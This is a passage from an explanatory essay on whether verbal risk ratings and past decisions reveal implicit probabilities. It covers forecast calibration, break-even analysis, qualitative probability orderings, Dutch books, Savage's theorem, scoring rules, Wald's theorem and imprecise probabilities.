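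The forecasts look less accurate on a second measure, mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Their error was 0.356, not much better than the 0.5 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Lehner and colleagues explain that the documents concentrate on difficult questions and on events that their writers thought would probably happen. If a forecaster publishes only forecasts of 75% and exactly three-quarters of them come true, her calibration is perfect, but her error still averages 0.375, because it is 0.25 three-quarters of the time and 0.75 the rest of the time.

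The study provides little evidence about words like "unlikely" because of the same concentration on probable events. Only 24 of the 187 events had inferred probabilities of about 30% or lower. Of the seven at about 20%, four happened. Seven events are too few to show either that readers misjudged the low end or that they can recover small probabilities from words.

### The reader's number and the writer's

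Good calibration shows that the documents contained information about likelihood and that readers could turn it into numbers. The writers may still not have had those numbers in mind, and Lehner and colleagues did not ask them. Similarly, you could estimate the temperature quite well from what people in the street are wearing, even if none of them thought of a number when they dressed.

Some writers might have refused to give a figure. Lehner and colleagues report that writers of such documents vigorously defended imprecise forecasts, and that many forecasters think numbers suggest an artificial precision. These writers may have had only a rough sense that an event was more likely than not. If three readers infer 70%, 80% and 90% from their wording, the average of 80% may be a useful forecast, but it would be wrong to say that the writers held an unstated belief of 80%.

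Asking writers afterwards what they meant doesn't solve the problem. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember a phrase like "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did. Gray was still troubled by the misunderstanding in 1977, 16 years after the invasion failed, and his account of what the phrase meant comes from a 1979 book. His 30% may be accurate, but the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should work, which suggests that the Chiefs may have agreed on the phrase more than on the number, as Kent's board did.

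### Ratings that describe the evidence

A writer can also use a likelihood word without expressing a degree of likelihood. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds an analyst could not estimate, and he forbade modifying it with words such as "barely" or "distinctly". An analyst who followed his rule and called an attack "possible" would mean only that it was neither certain nor impossible.

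Krause, Fox and Judson (1995), in *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?*, extended this idea to a whole set of ratings. They were working on whether new chemicals cause cancer. Numerical estimates of this risk were especially unreliable because researchers often had to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in humans, and different methods of extrapolating from the same data gave risks that differed by many orders of magnitude. A British government committee had declined to support the routine use of quantitative risk assessment for such chemicals.

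In their prototype program, a rating depends on the pattern of arguments for and against a claim. The program searches a chemical's structure for features that scientists associate with cancer, then looks for reasons why the hazard would or would not arise in the circumstances. When the user asked about guinea pigs exposed to aniline, an industrial chemical, the program rated the case for cancer "equivocal". Fatty tissue would easily absorb the chemical, which counted in favour, but the animals were unlikely to convert it into a form that directly causes cancer, which counted against. The rating changed to "improbable" when the value for absorption into fat was lower.

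"Equivocal" here means at least one argument on each side. Three strong arguments for a hazard and one weak argument against it get the same rating as evenly balanced arguments, so nobody can translate the word into a range of probabilities. The program could also attach numbers to its conclusions, and for aniline it gave a range of 0.68 to 0.76, which ODNI would call "likely". But Krause and colleagues chose the inputs partly arbitrarily, as an illustration, and did not use the numbers to define "equivocal".

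Regulators have used such ratings too. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's scheme, as Krause and colleagues describe it, a chemical was a "known human carcinogen" if studies of people had established a causal link, and a "possible" one if there was sufficient evidence from animals but inadequate evidence from people. These labels describe the strength of the evidence that a chemical can cause cancer, not the chance that an exposed person will get it, which could be tiny for a "known" carcinogen at ordinary doses.

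Krause and colleagues left open whether people's ordinary use of such words fits definitions based on arguments. Glasspool and Fox tested this on 33 students in *Understanding probability words by constructing concrete mental models* (1999). They paired five words, including "probable" and "improbable", with five phrases about reasons, and asked whether a statement using one followed from a statement using the other. Of those who gave a definite answer, 84% agreed that if something is "probable", there are better reasons to believe it than to doubt it, and 97% agreed with the converse.

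Glasspool and Fox then tried to predict the answers with two models. In the first, "probable" meant a probability above 0.5, and in the second it meant that supporting arguments outweighed opposing ones. Both models' predictions correlated at 0.91 with the students' answers. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to think that people store such words as ranges of probability. It doesn't favour the alternative much either, because every question mentioned reasons, which invited the students to think about arguments.

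Writers who rate evidence still risk misleading readers who expect a probability. ODNI separates an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement from the likelihood of the event, and bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. Yet Friedman and colleagues argue that many analysts treat them as interchangeable. The intelligence agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election defined a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. It gave levels of confidence instead, so readers had to guess from "high confidence" how likely the conclusions were to be true.

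Argument-based ratings are a counterexample to the claim about language, provided that writer and reader share the definitions. They are less useful for deciding what to do. Krause and colleagues admitted that they had no rule for acting on such a rating, and intended their program to help set priorities for further investigation. If a laboratory's staff can test only one of two "equivocal" chemicals, their choice may imply something about how likely each is to be dangerous, as the committee's spending decision did, even though the word "equivocal" does not.

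## How much can be recovered from a ranking or a decision?

People often act on a risk without describing it, and a defender of the argument can point to what they did. A company that pays for a second safety valve presumably thinks an accident is likely enough to justify the price. If we know the price, the size of the loss and how much the valve helps, we can calculate the lowest probability of an accident that would justify the purchase.

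Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a precaution costing C cuts that probability by a fraction e. The precaution reduces the expected loss from pL to (1 − e)pL, a saving of epL. It is worth its cost if epL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(eL), the break-even probability.

For example, a company might pay $2 million to halve the chance of a $1 billion accident at one of its plants. The payment makes sense only if the company puts the probability of the accident above the break-even point of 0.4% ($2 million divided by half of $1 billion). The same company might decline to pay $3 million to halve the chance of a $300 million accident at a smaller plant. Declining makes sense only if it puts the probability of that accident below 2% ($3 million divided by half of $300 million).

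Each decision gives only a bound on the probability. Paying would have been as sensible at 50% as at 1%, and refusing as sensible at one in a billion as at 1%. If the company thinks the accident is equally likely at both plants, the two decisions together put its probability between 0.4% and 2%, a fivefold range. To get a single figure, we would need to know the highest price the company would have paid, and records of decisions rarely include that.

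Regulators use the same calculation before they decide. Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification* for US agencies that cannot quantify a rule's benefits. The agency would ask how high the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. An official who thinks the chance of an accident is between 1% and 10% can approve the $2 million precaution without choosing a figure, because the whole range is above 0.4%.

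In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) agrees that a bound is easier to give than a point estimate. But agencies use break-even analysis only when they are too uncertain to give an estimate, and Farber doubts that their bounds will be reliable in those cases. He cites the failure to anticipate that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown, or that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout. An official who never considers such outcomes will set her upper bound too low.

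The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applied the method to its airport body scanners. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts their cost at about $205 million a year. To cover this, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years (about 0.04 to 0.19 a year), depending on the size of the aircraft. If they stop only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, there would have to be twice as many such attacks for the scanners to break even. TSA counted only the direct costs of an attack, and adding the damage to the wider economy would lower the number of attacks the scanners must prevent.

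### What a ranking allows

People who won't put a price on a precaution may still be willing to say which outcomes are more likely. In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) note that such comparisons appear more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates. They add that a language restricted to comparisons "vastly underdetermines numerical content".

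Suppose an engineer ranks four possible causes of a fault, A, B, C and D, from most to least likely, and is sure that exactly one of them is responsible, so their probabilities add up to 1. A's probability is between 1/4 and 1, because four numbers all below 1/4 cannot add up to 1. B's is at most 1/2, because A is at least as likely as B. By the same reasoning, C's is at most 1/3 and D's is at most 1/4. Any of these three could be 0.

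We can also average over all the assignments that fit the ranking. Each one is a mixture of four extreme cases: all the probability on A, half each on A and B, a third each on A, B and C, and a quarter on each cause. If every assignment gets equal weight, their average equals the average of these four cases, so A's average probability is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52.

| Cause | Lowest | Highest | Average |
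|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 1/4 | 0.06 |

These averages are known as rank order centroid weights, and Llamazares, who studies how to score ranked votes, singles them out among the ways of turning ranks into numbers. They are a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the ranking, but they treat every assignment consistent with it as equally plausible, which the engineer never said. Another rule sets the probabilities in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives D 0.10. A third uses the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which gives D 0.12, almost twice the 0.06 from the centroid weights. All three rules fit the engineer's ranking, so the ranking alone can't determine which figure is right.

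The engineer's ranking set a minimum for A's probability only because the four causes covered every possibility. A list of catastrophes doesn't cover every possibility. Suppose an official ranks a pandemic above a nuclear war, and a nuclear war above an asteroid impact, for the coming year. She might give them probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.0001%, or she might think each is a million times less likely than that. Either way, the order is the same and nearly all the probability is on "none of these". If she adds that "none of these" is the most likely outcome, we learn only that no catastrophe on her list has a probability above 1/2.

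She could fix the scale by including events whose probabilities she knows, such as the draw of a particular ticket in a fair lottery with n tickets. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) proved that if a person's comparisons satisfy a few simple axioms, comparing an event with combinations of such equally likely events confines its probability to a range no wider than 1/n. Ten flips of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences, so they can locate a probability to within about 0.1 percentage points.

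This result helps defenders of the argument by turning a series of "likelier than" judgements into a numerical range. The safety committee could ask whether the chemical accident is less likely this year than 13 heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192. If the members say yes, they have put the accident below the threshold of 1 in 5,000 without stating a number. Suppes himself doubted that people naturally think this way. He thought a patient deciding whether to have major surgery, for example, would be unlikely to find it helpful to think about sequences of coin flips.

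### An ordering that fits no probability

All the rankings so far fit many sets of probabilities, but some orderings fit none. The trouble arises when people compare combinations of outcomes, such as "A or B" with "C". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed axioms for such comparisons, which van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out for a finite number of possibilities. In words, they are:

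1. A certain event is likelier than an impossible one.
2. No event is less likely than an impossible one.
3. Of any two events, at least one is as likely as the other.
4. If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
5. Adding the same possibilities to two events, when neither event includes any of them already, leaves their order unchanged.

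De Finetti conjectured that any ordering that satisfied these axioms would match some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an example that has five possibilities. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of five components, a, b, c, d and e, caused a fault, and makes four judgements:

- "a or b" is likelier than "c".
- "a or c" is likelier than "b or d".
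- "b or c" is likelier than "a or e".
- "d or e" is likelier than "a, b or c".

Any three of these judgements fit some set of probabilities, but all four together do not. The four likelier events include a, b and c twice each, and d and e once each. The four less likely events include them the same number of times, so the probabilities in each group have the same total, yet the judgements require the less likely group to have a smaller one. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that these judgements can nonetheless belong to a complete ordering that satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms.

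In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a form of the condition that de Finetti had missed. It applies to any two lists of events of the same length, in which each possible outcome belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. If every event in one list is at least as likely as its partner in the other, then each event must be exactly as likely as its partner. An ordering that satisfies this condition and the first three axioms always matches some set of probabilities.

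Ibeling and colleagues explain why Scott's condition is enough. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. If the inequalities have no solution, some of them must add up to a contradiction like the engineer's, and Scott's condition rules out all such contradictions.

Checking Scott's condition is laborious. Ten possibilities make 1,024 events and over half a million pairs to compare, and the condition also applies to longer lists. Mathematicians have had trouble determining how long the lists need to be. Conder and Slinko's *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* refutes one proposed answer.

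So someone can compare events in an orderly way without having implicit probabilities. This probably matters little to a safety committee, which ranks a handful of hazards and seldom compares combinations of them. At least one set of probabilities always fits a ranked list of separate outcomes, and an engineer who saw the sum above would presumably change one of her judgements. A more serious problem in practice is that, as Suppes points out, more than one set of probabilities will generally fit an ordering even when it satisfies Scott's condition.

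### Probability or loss?

Unlike a ranking, the break-even rule gives numerical bounds on the probability, but only if we know the loss, L. A decision-maker who cares only about expected loss responds to the product of probability and loss, so halving the probability and doubling the loss would not change their choice. This is an identification problem, because we cannot determine the probability and the loss separately, however many such choices we observe.

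Richard Posner, an American judge, inferred a probability from government spending. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) argues that asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism deserve more thought and response than they get. Parson (2007) reviewed it critically in *The Big One*. The magazine Reason reports Posner's calculation for a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, the loss comes to $1 quadrillion. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, so Posner calculated an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. He thought the true probability was much higher.

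Posner's figure assumes that the research would prevent the attack altogether. If it cut the chance by only a tenth, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000. Either way, the spending gives only a lower bound, because it would also make sense at any higher probability, including the one Posner believed. An upper bound has to come from something the government declined to do. Suppose it refused to spend another $1 billion that would have cut the chance by 1%. That would imply a probability below 1 in 10,000 if officials accepted Posner's value for the loss, but below 1 in 1,000 if they thought the loss was a tenth as large.

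Spending can also be used to infer how much people care about a catastrophe, if its probability is taken as given. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?* recounts how the economist William Nordhaus did this when criticising another economist, Martin Weitzman, for assuming that societies would pay unlimited amounts to avert a minute chance of the end of civilisation. Nordhaus calculated that, on Weitzman's reasoning, the world would pay $10 trillion to prevent a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Since people spend nothing like that, he concluded that they are not so averse to catastrophe. Posner instead took the loss as given and inferred the probability. We cannot tell from low spending alone which of them was right to treat his quantity as known.

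US agencies reason as Nordhaus did when they put a value on safety. If people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the agencies infer a "value of a statistical life" of $9 million. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, but Sunstein warns that a car worker may find it hard to know the risks of his workplace. If he believes that a 1-in-100,000 risk is 1 in 50,000, his $90 implies a value of only $4.5 million.

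Using sums of money whose size everyone agrees on doesn't completely solve the problem, because the same sum can be worth more in some circumstances than in others. Suppose a resident will pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the accident at the chemical plant happens, which seems to imply a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the accident would destroy her house, each dollar might be worth twice as much to her afterwards, and then the same price would imply 1 in 2,000. If she expected the accident to leave her too ill to enjoy money as much, so that each dollar was worth half as much to her, it would imply 1 in 500.

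Economists call a person's values state-dependent when the value of a consequence to that person depends on what else has happened. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theory of how to derive probabilities from preferences in 1954. It yields a unique set of probabilities for anyone who satisfies its axioms. But the uniqueness depends on treating each consequence as equally valuable whatever else has happened, and the person's choices alone cannot establish that.

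### Other reasons for the same choice

Risk aversion changes the probability that a payment implies. If the company that paid $2 million is so averse to a $1 billion accident that it counts the loss as $2 billion, paying makes sense at any probability above 0.2%, half the original threshold. Its aversion may also depend on the other risks it faces. A summary from the American Economic Association describes research arguing that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for global disasters, because people's willingness to take on a risk depends partly on how much risk they already bear. A reliable plan to protect power grids might therefore change how much a society would pay for protection against asteroids, even if its estimate of the chance of an impact stayed the same.

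A committee with a fixed budget may refuse a project that it thinks is worth the cost. Suppose that each of the safety committee's two projects costs $500,000 and would halve the risk it addresses. Preparing for the chemical accident is then worth the cost if the accident's yearly probability is above 1 in 10,000. The flood defences save $1 million a year on average, and the chemical project saves less than that unless the probability is above 1 in 5,000. If the members think the probability is 1 in 7,500, both projects are worth the cost, but a committee that can afford only one should choose the flood defences. Its refusal to fund the chemical project therefore wouldn't show that the members think the probability is below 1 in 10,000.

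Some agencies follow rules that disregard the size of a loss if its probability is low enough. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes how common it is in US risk regulation for decisions to depend partly on whether an outcome's probability is above or below some low threshold. Suppose an agency ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million, and refuses to spend $1,000 to prevent a $10 billion loss. Applying the break-even rule to that refusal gives a probability below 1 in 10 million, but the agency may believe the probability is 1 in 2 million.

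A sense of duty can also lead an agency to approve a precaution that costs more than its measurable benefits. Sunstein describes a 2014 US Department of Transportation rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, against quantifiable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead partly because the victims are often very young children, and the driver is sometimes their own parent. Someone who knew only the cost and the department's standard money values would infer that it expected at least 1.4 times as many accidents as it actually did.

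The law explains much of TSA's decision about scanners. Congress had told its parent department to give high priority to equipment that detects explosives and non-metallic weapons, and TSA began installing scanners in 2008. It issued the 2016 rule to comply with a court order, and added the break-even analysis after public comment on the draft. That analysis estimates how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to pay for themselves. TSA didn't choose the scanners because of that estimate, so it is poor evidence of how likely officials thought an attack was.

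Finally, the decision-maker may never have thought about the risk. Farber notes that people tend to treat small risks as zero, and that an agency can come to disregard a danger after approving similar projects for years without an accident. A manager who has never imagined a particular accident will spend nothing to prevent it, however cheap the precaution. The break-even rule would imply that she assigns it a probability very close to zero, but she has formed no opinion, and might think the accident quite likely if someone described it to her.

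### Asking for more choices

Defenders of the argument can reply that these are problems with guessing from past decisions, and that we can learn much more by asking people to make new decisions. Suppose the company's managers agree on the size of the loss and on how well a precaution works. They say they would pay $3 million to halve the chance of a $1 billion accident, but not $8 million. If they care only about expected loss, their probability is between 0.6% and 1.6%. If they would also pay $5 million, it is above 1%. Each further answer narrows the range, until they reach a price at which they can't say whether they would pay.

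Varying the loss helps to detect risk aversion. If the managers would pay up to $500,000 to halve the chance of a $100 million accident, the break-even rule gives a probability of 1%. Suppose they then learn that the same accident, still equally likely, would actually cost $1 billion. If they would now pay up to $10 million to halve its chance, the rule gives 2%. Their probability hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the extra weight they give to larger losses.

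An even better question leaves out the value of the loss. The safety committee could choose between halving the chance of the chemical accident and halving a known 1-in-5,000 chance of another accident that would do the same damage. If the members prefer the first, they must think the chemical accident has a probability above 1 in 5,000, whether they value the damage at $10 billion or $20 billion. Budgets and legal duties no longer matter either, if the members treat the two projects as otherwise identical.

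These methods can narrow the range considerably, but they may not recover a belief that the members already had. Suppes thought that people construct a belief when asked about it, rather than retrieving a fixed one from memory, and that slight changes in the situation can affect the result. If he is right, the committee could answer a dozen such questions and arrive at a useful range for the chemical accident, even though its members had no such range in mind when they rated the likelihood "low" and paid for the flood defences.

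## Does rationality require an explicit probability?

If the committee's members had no probability in mind when they rated the accident "low", a defender of the argument can still say they ought to have had one. Philosophers and statisticians usually support this claim with four mathematical results, about bets, preferences, accuracy and decision rules. Each result shows that there is a penalty for holding judgements that are inconsistent with each other, but it is less clear that any of them shows a penalty for having no probability in mind.

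### Bets that lose whatever happens

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and, independently, de Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price. If you are 5% sure of something, $5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, and you should be as willing to sell the ticket for $5 as to buy it.

Suppose the chemical accident could happen in three ways (a leak, a fire or a runaway reaction), and at most one of them can occur. A committee member prices a $100 ticket on each at $5, and a $100 ticket on "any of the three" also at $5. A bookmaker sells her the three separate tickets for $15 and buys the fourth from her for $5. If there is no accident, no ticket pays and she has lost $10. If there is a fire, she collects $100 on the fire ticket but pays out $100 on "any of the three", so she has still lost $10.

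Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against any prices that break the rules of probability, which here require the fourth ticket to cost $15. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, two mathematicians independently proved in 1955 that, roughly, nobody can construct a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules.

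Verbal ratings can hide the same error, which numbers would expose. Suppose the member says that each of the three routes is unlikely and that the accident as a whole is unlikely. If she means 5% every time, she has made the mistake that cost her $10. If she means 5% for each route and 15% for the whole, she has made no mistake. If she follows ODNI's scale, on which "unlikely" starts at 20%, the three routes add up to at least 60%, so she should have called the accident "likely".

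But the threat of losing money is a weak reason to avoid the error. The member can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of the trades would give her a guaranteed $10. It seems better to treat the loss as a sign that her prices are inconsistent. The three separate tickets together pay exactly what the fourth pays, so she has put two prices on the same thing. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* similarly compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" to believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Both are inconsistent, whether or not anyone exploits them.

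But the argument assumes that she has a single price at which she would buy or sell each ticket. Suppose instead that she would buy a ticket on any one route for up to $2 and sell it for $8 or more, and would buy "any of the three" for up to $6 and sell it for $24 or more. The bookmaker can get at most $6 from her for the three separate tickets, and must pay her at least $24 for the fourth. The reverse trade is just as bad for him. She is therefore safe from a Dutch book, even though she has no single probability for any of the outcomes.

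### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from preferences, does produce a single number. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the basic set-up in lecture notes for economics students. In outline, the derivation goes like this:

1. List the possible states of the world, such as "accident" and "no accident", and the possible consequences for the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state.
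2. Have the person rank every act, including imaginary ones such as "win $1,000 if the accident happens and nothing otherwise".
3. Check the ranking against some axioms. It must be complete, so that for any two acts she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state must not affect her choice between them. Which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize.
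4. Infer which events she thinks are likelier. If she would rather win the prize on X than on Y, she thinks X is likelier than Y.
5. Turn these comparisons into numbers with coin flips, as in Suppes's method, but with sequences as long as she likes.

Savage proved that a person whose ranking satisfies all his axioms chooses as if she had exactly one set of probabilities and preferred whatever had the highest expected value. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that the theory is a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, and that a rational person need not calculate expected values or even have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the derived probabilities need not be her actual beliefs, though the best explanation of her choices may be that they are.

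### Beaten in every outcome

The accuracy argument uses a scoring rule instead of bets and preferences. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The table compares the total penalties for the committee member's incoherent forecast and a coherent one across all four events.

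| Forecast | Penalty if no accident | Penalty if one route happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each route, 5% for the whole | 0.0100 | 1.8100 |
| 2.5% for each route, 7.5% for the whole | 0.0075 | 1.8075 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every outcome. They also proved that no coherent forecast is outperformed by another in this way.

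Predd and colleagues' proof requires a finite number of events and a scoring rule that is continuous and "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but it would not be if it used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. Someone who was 60% sure would then expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.47 for saying 65%, so she would have a reason to exaggerate. The proof also adds up the scores of separate events, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives similar results under much weaker conditions.

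The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Ben Levinstein's objection that the importance of being accurate about something can depend on what happens. For example, knowing which route an accident would take matters much more if there is an accident. Levinstein showed that if the weights in the score vary in this way, the scoring rule is no longer proper and the argument fails.

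The argument also doesn't determine how the member should correct her forecast. The rival forecast in the table lowers the probability of each route to 2.5%, but she may have good evidence for 5%. She should then raise the overall probability to 15% instead. Her new forecast would be coherent, but if no accident happened, its penalty would be 0.03, three times the original.

More importantly, Predd and colleagues define a forecast as a list of numbers. A person who offers no numbers gets no score, so no rival can beat her. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy devised a way to score people who say only which of two things they are more confident of, assuming that they can compare every pair. Even with transitivity as a further assumption, they can show only that such a person's ordering fits a "belief function". A belief function is more general than a probability, because its values for separate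 possibilities need not add up to its value for the whole.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for making decisions when the true state of the world is unknown. Suppose the new plant's design is either sound or flawed, and the committee has three options, with these losses in millions of dollars:

| Option | Design sound | Design flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
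| Install alarms | 8 | 60 |
| Rebuild | 10 | 10 |

Installing alarms is a mistake whatever the committee believes about the design. Tossing a coin between doing nothing and rebuilding would give an average loss of 5 if the design was sound and 55 if it was flawed, and both losses are lower than those from installing alarms. Alarms therefore never have the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of a flaw.

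If the alarms were better, with losses of 3 and 40, no other option or mixture of options would beat them in both states, and they would have the lowest expected loss when the probability of a flaw is between about 5% and 19%. Wald's theorem extends this result to rules that respond to data, such as "rebuild if the inspector finds a crack". Under suitable conditions, any rule that no other rule beats will minimise expected loss for some set of probabilities, or come as close to doing so as we like.

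*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a blog post that criticises the use of such theorems, gives their typical conditions. The set of possible states must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and the loss must be convex, so that the loss from a compromise between two answers is never more than the average of their losses. The post calls this the best argument for probabilistic reasoning, but objects that the theorem does not support any particular starting probabilities.

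In the example, doing nothing is the best option if the probability of a flaw is below 5%, so a committee that ignored the danger would pass Wald's test. A committee that chose the better alarms would also pass, even if it had never considered a probability between 5% and 19%. The theorem guarantees that some probability fits a sensible choice, but not that the people who made the choice believed that probability.

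### The assumption that every pair can be compared

Three of these results allow a person to have no single probability. She can have different prices for buying and selling, offer no forecast for anyone to score, and choose any option that no other option beats. Savage's theorem does not allow this, because its completeness axiom requires her to rank every pair of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes even completeness and transitivity as contentious.

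To see what completeness demands, suppose a committee member is offered a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the chemical accident happens this year, and the other pays $1,000 if 13 coin flips all come up heads. She may say that she has no idea which to choose. If she finds the bets equally good, raising the first prize to $1,001 would make her prefer the first bet. If the extra dollar makes no difference to her, she is undecided rather than indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this test to answer the objection that behaviour cannot distinguish indecision from indifference.

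A defender of completeness can reply that the person offered the bets must eventually choose one, and that her choice will reveal a preference. The philosopher James Joyce answers that we need to know more about someone's state of mind to tell whether her behaviour reveals what she wants. If she picks the first bet because somebody is waiting for an answer, we have little reason to conclude that she thinks the accident is more likely than 1 in 8,192.

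Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, denies that completeness is even an ideal to aim for. If he is right, the defenders can't appeal to it as one. He argues that a person with complete preferences must have a definite probability for every hypothesis, even when the evidence is too poor to justify one. Elga (2010) notes in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that Kaplan called the demand for exact probabilities "the sin of false precision".

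The theorem is still useful without the completeness axiom. Suppose the member's incomplete ranking can be completed in several ways that satisfy the other axioms. Each completed ranking yields its own set of probabilities, and together these sets represent what she believes. The theorem then supports a weaker requirement, that at least one set of probabilities should fit her judgements. The member who gave 5% to each route and 5% to the whole violates this requirement, but a colleague who says only that the accident is less likely than a flood satisfies it.

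### The case for a range

Imprecise probability uses a range or set of probabilities in place of a single number. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that we can't give a numerical value to the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Later philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Joyce, went further, arguing that exact probabilities can be unreasonable even for someone with unlimited time and computing power, because the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

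Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. For Alexander's two coins, one known to be fair and one of unknown bias, the evidence has the same balance but different weight. Alexander gave both 50%, but Joyce keeps that figure only for the fair coin and represents belief about the other as the whole range from 0 to 100%. Supporters of exact probabilities reply that the difference already shows in how a person would respond to new evidence. One toss that lands heads should barely change her view of the fair coin but should change her view of the other considerably. This is a good answer about beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

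Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example involves a preference of that kind. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, while the second implies the opposite, because both of its bets include yellow.

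A range of probabilities does fit these choices. The probability of red is 1/3, and that of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose red (1/3 against 0) and then "blue or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people treat the urn like an offer from a stranger, who may have rigged the odds, and some experiments find the pattern less common than one would expect from its fame. Many people do choose this way, but that doesn't show that they are right to.

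Ordinary calculations can also produce ranges. Suppose each of a plant's two safety valves has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both valves fail is 0.01%. If the same fault always disables both, it is 1%. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1%, and any exact figure would go beyond her evidence.

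Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents a group that disagrees better than an average does. Suppose one committee member thinks each of two valves has a 1/3 chance of failing, another thinks 2/3, and both consider the failures independent. They put the chance of both valves failing at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. But their average for each valve is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The averaged figures therefore imply that the failures tend to occur together, which neither member believes.

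A range can be too wide to be useful. If someone starts with the full range from 0 to 100%, evidence that falls short of certain proof or disproof will leave it unchanged, because such evidence can't move a probability of 0 or 100%. A slightly narrower range avoids this. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a design is flawed as if it is sound would change a range of 1–99% for the probability of a flaw to about 9–99.9%.

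### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that there is no good account of how a person with a range of probabilities should act. He describes two bets on whether it will rain, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so rejecting both is foolish for someone who cares only about money and knows that both offers are coming.

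A person with a single probability of rain never rejects both bets, because she finds A attractive if that probability is below 60% and B attractive if it is above 40%. But if her probability is a range from 10% to 80%, some probabilities in the range favour taking each bet and others favour refusing it, so it seems she may refuse A and then, for the same reason, refuse B.

Elga considers several rules that would stop the bettor from refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and that goes beyond her evidence if an exact probability does. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she has just done, but then choosing to wear a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that when B arrives, its consequences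 are the same as if nobody had offered her A, so if she cares only about money, her earlier refusal can't make it irrational to refuse B. He concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

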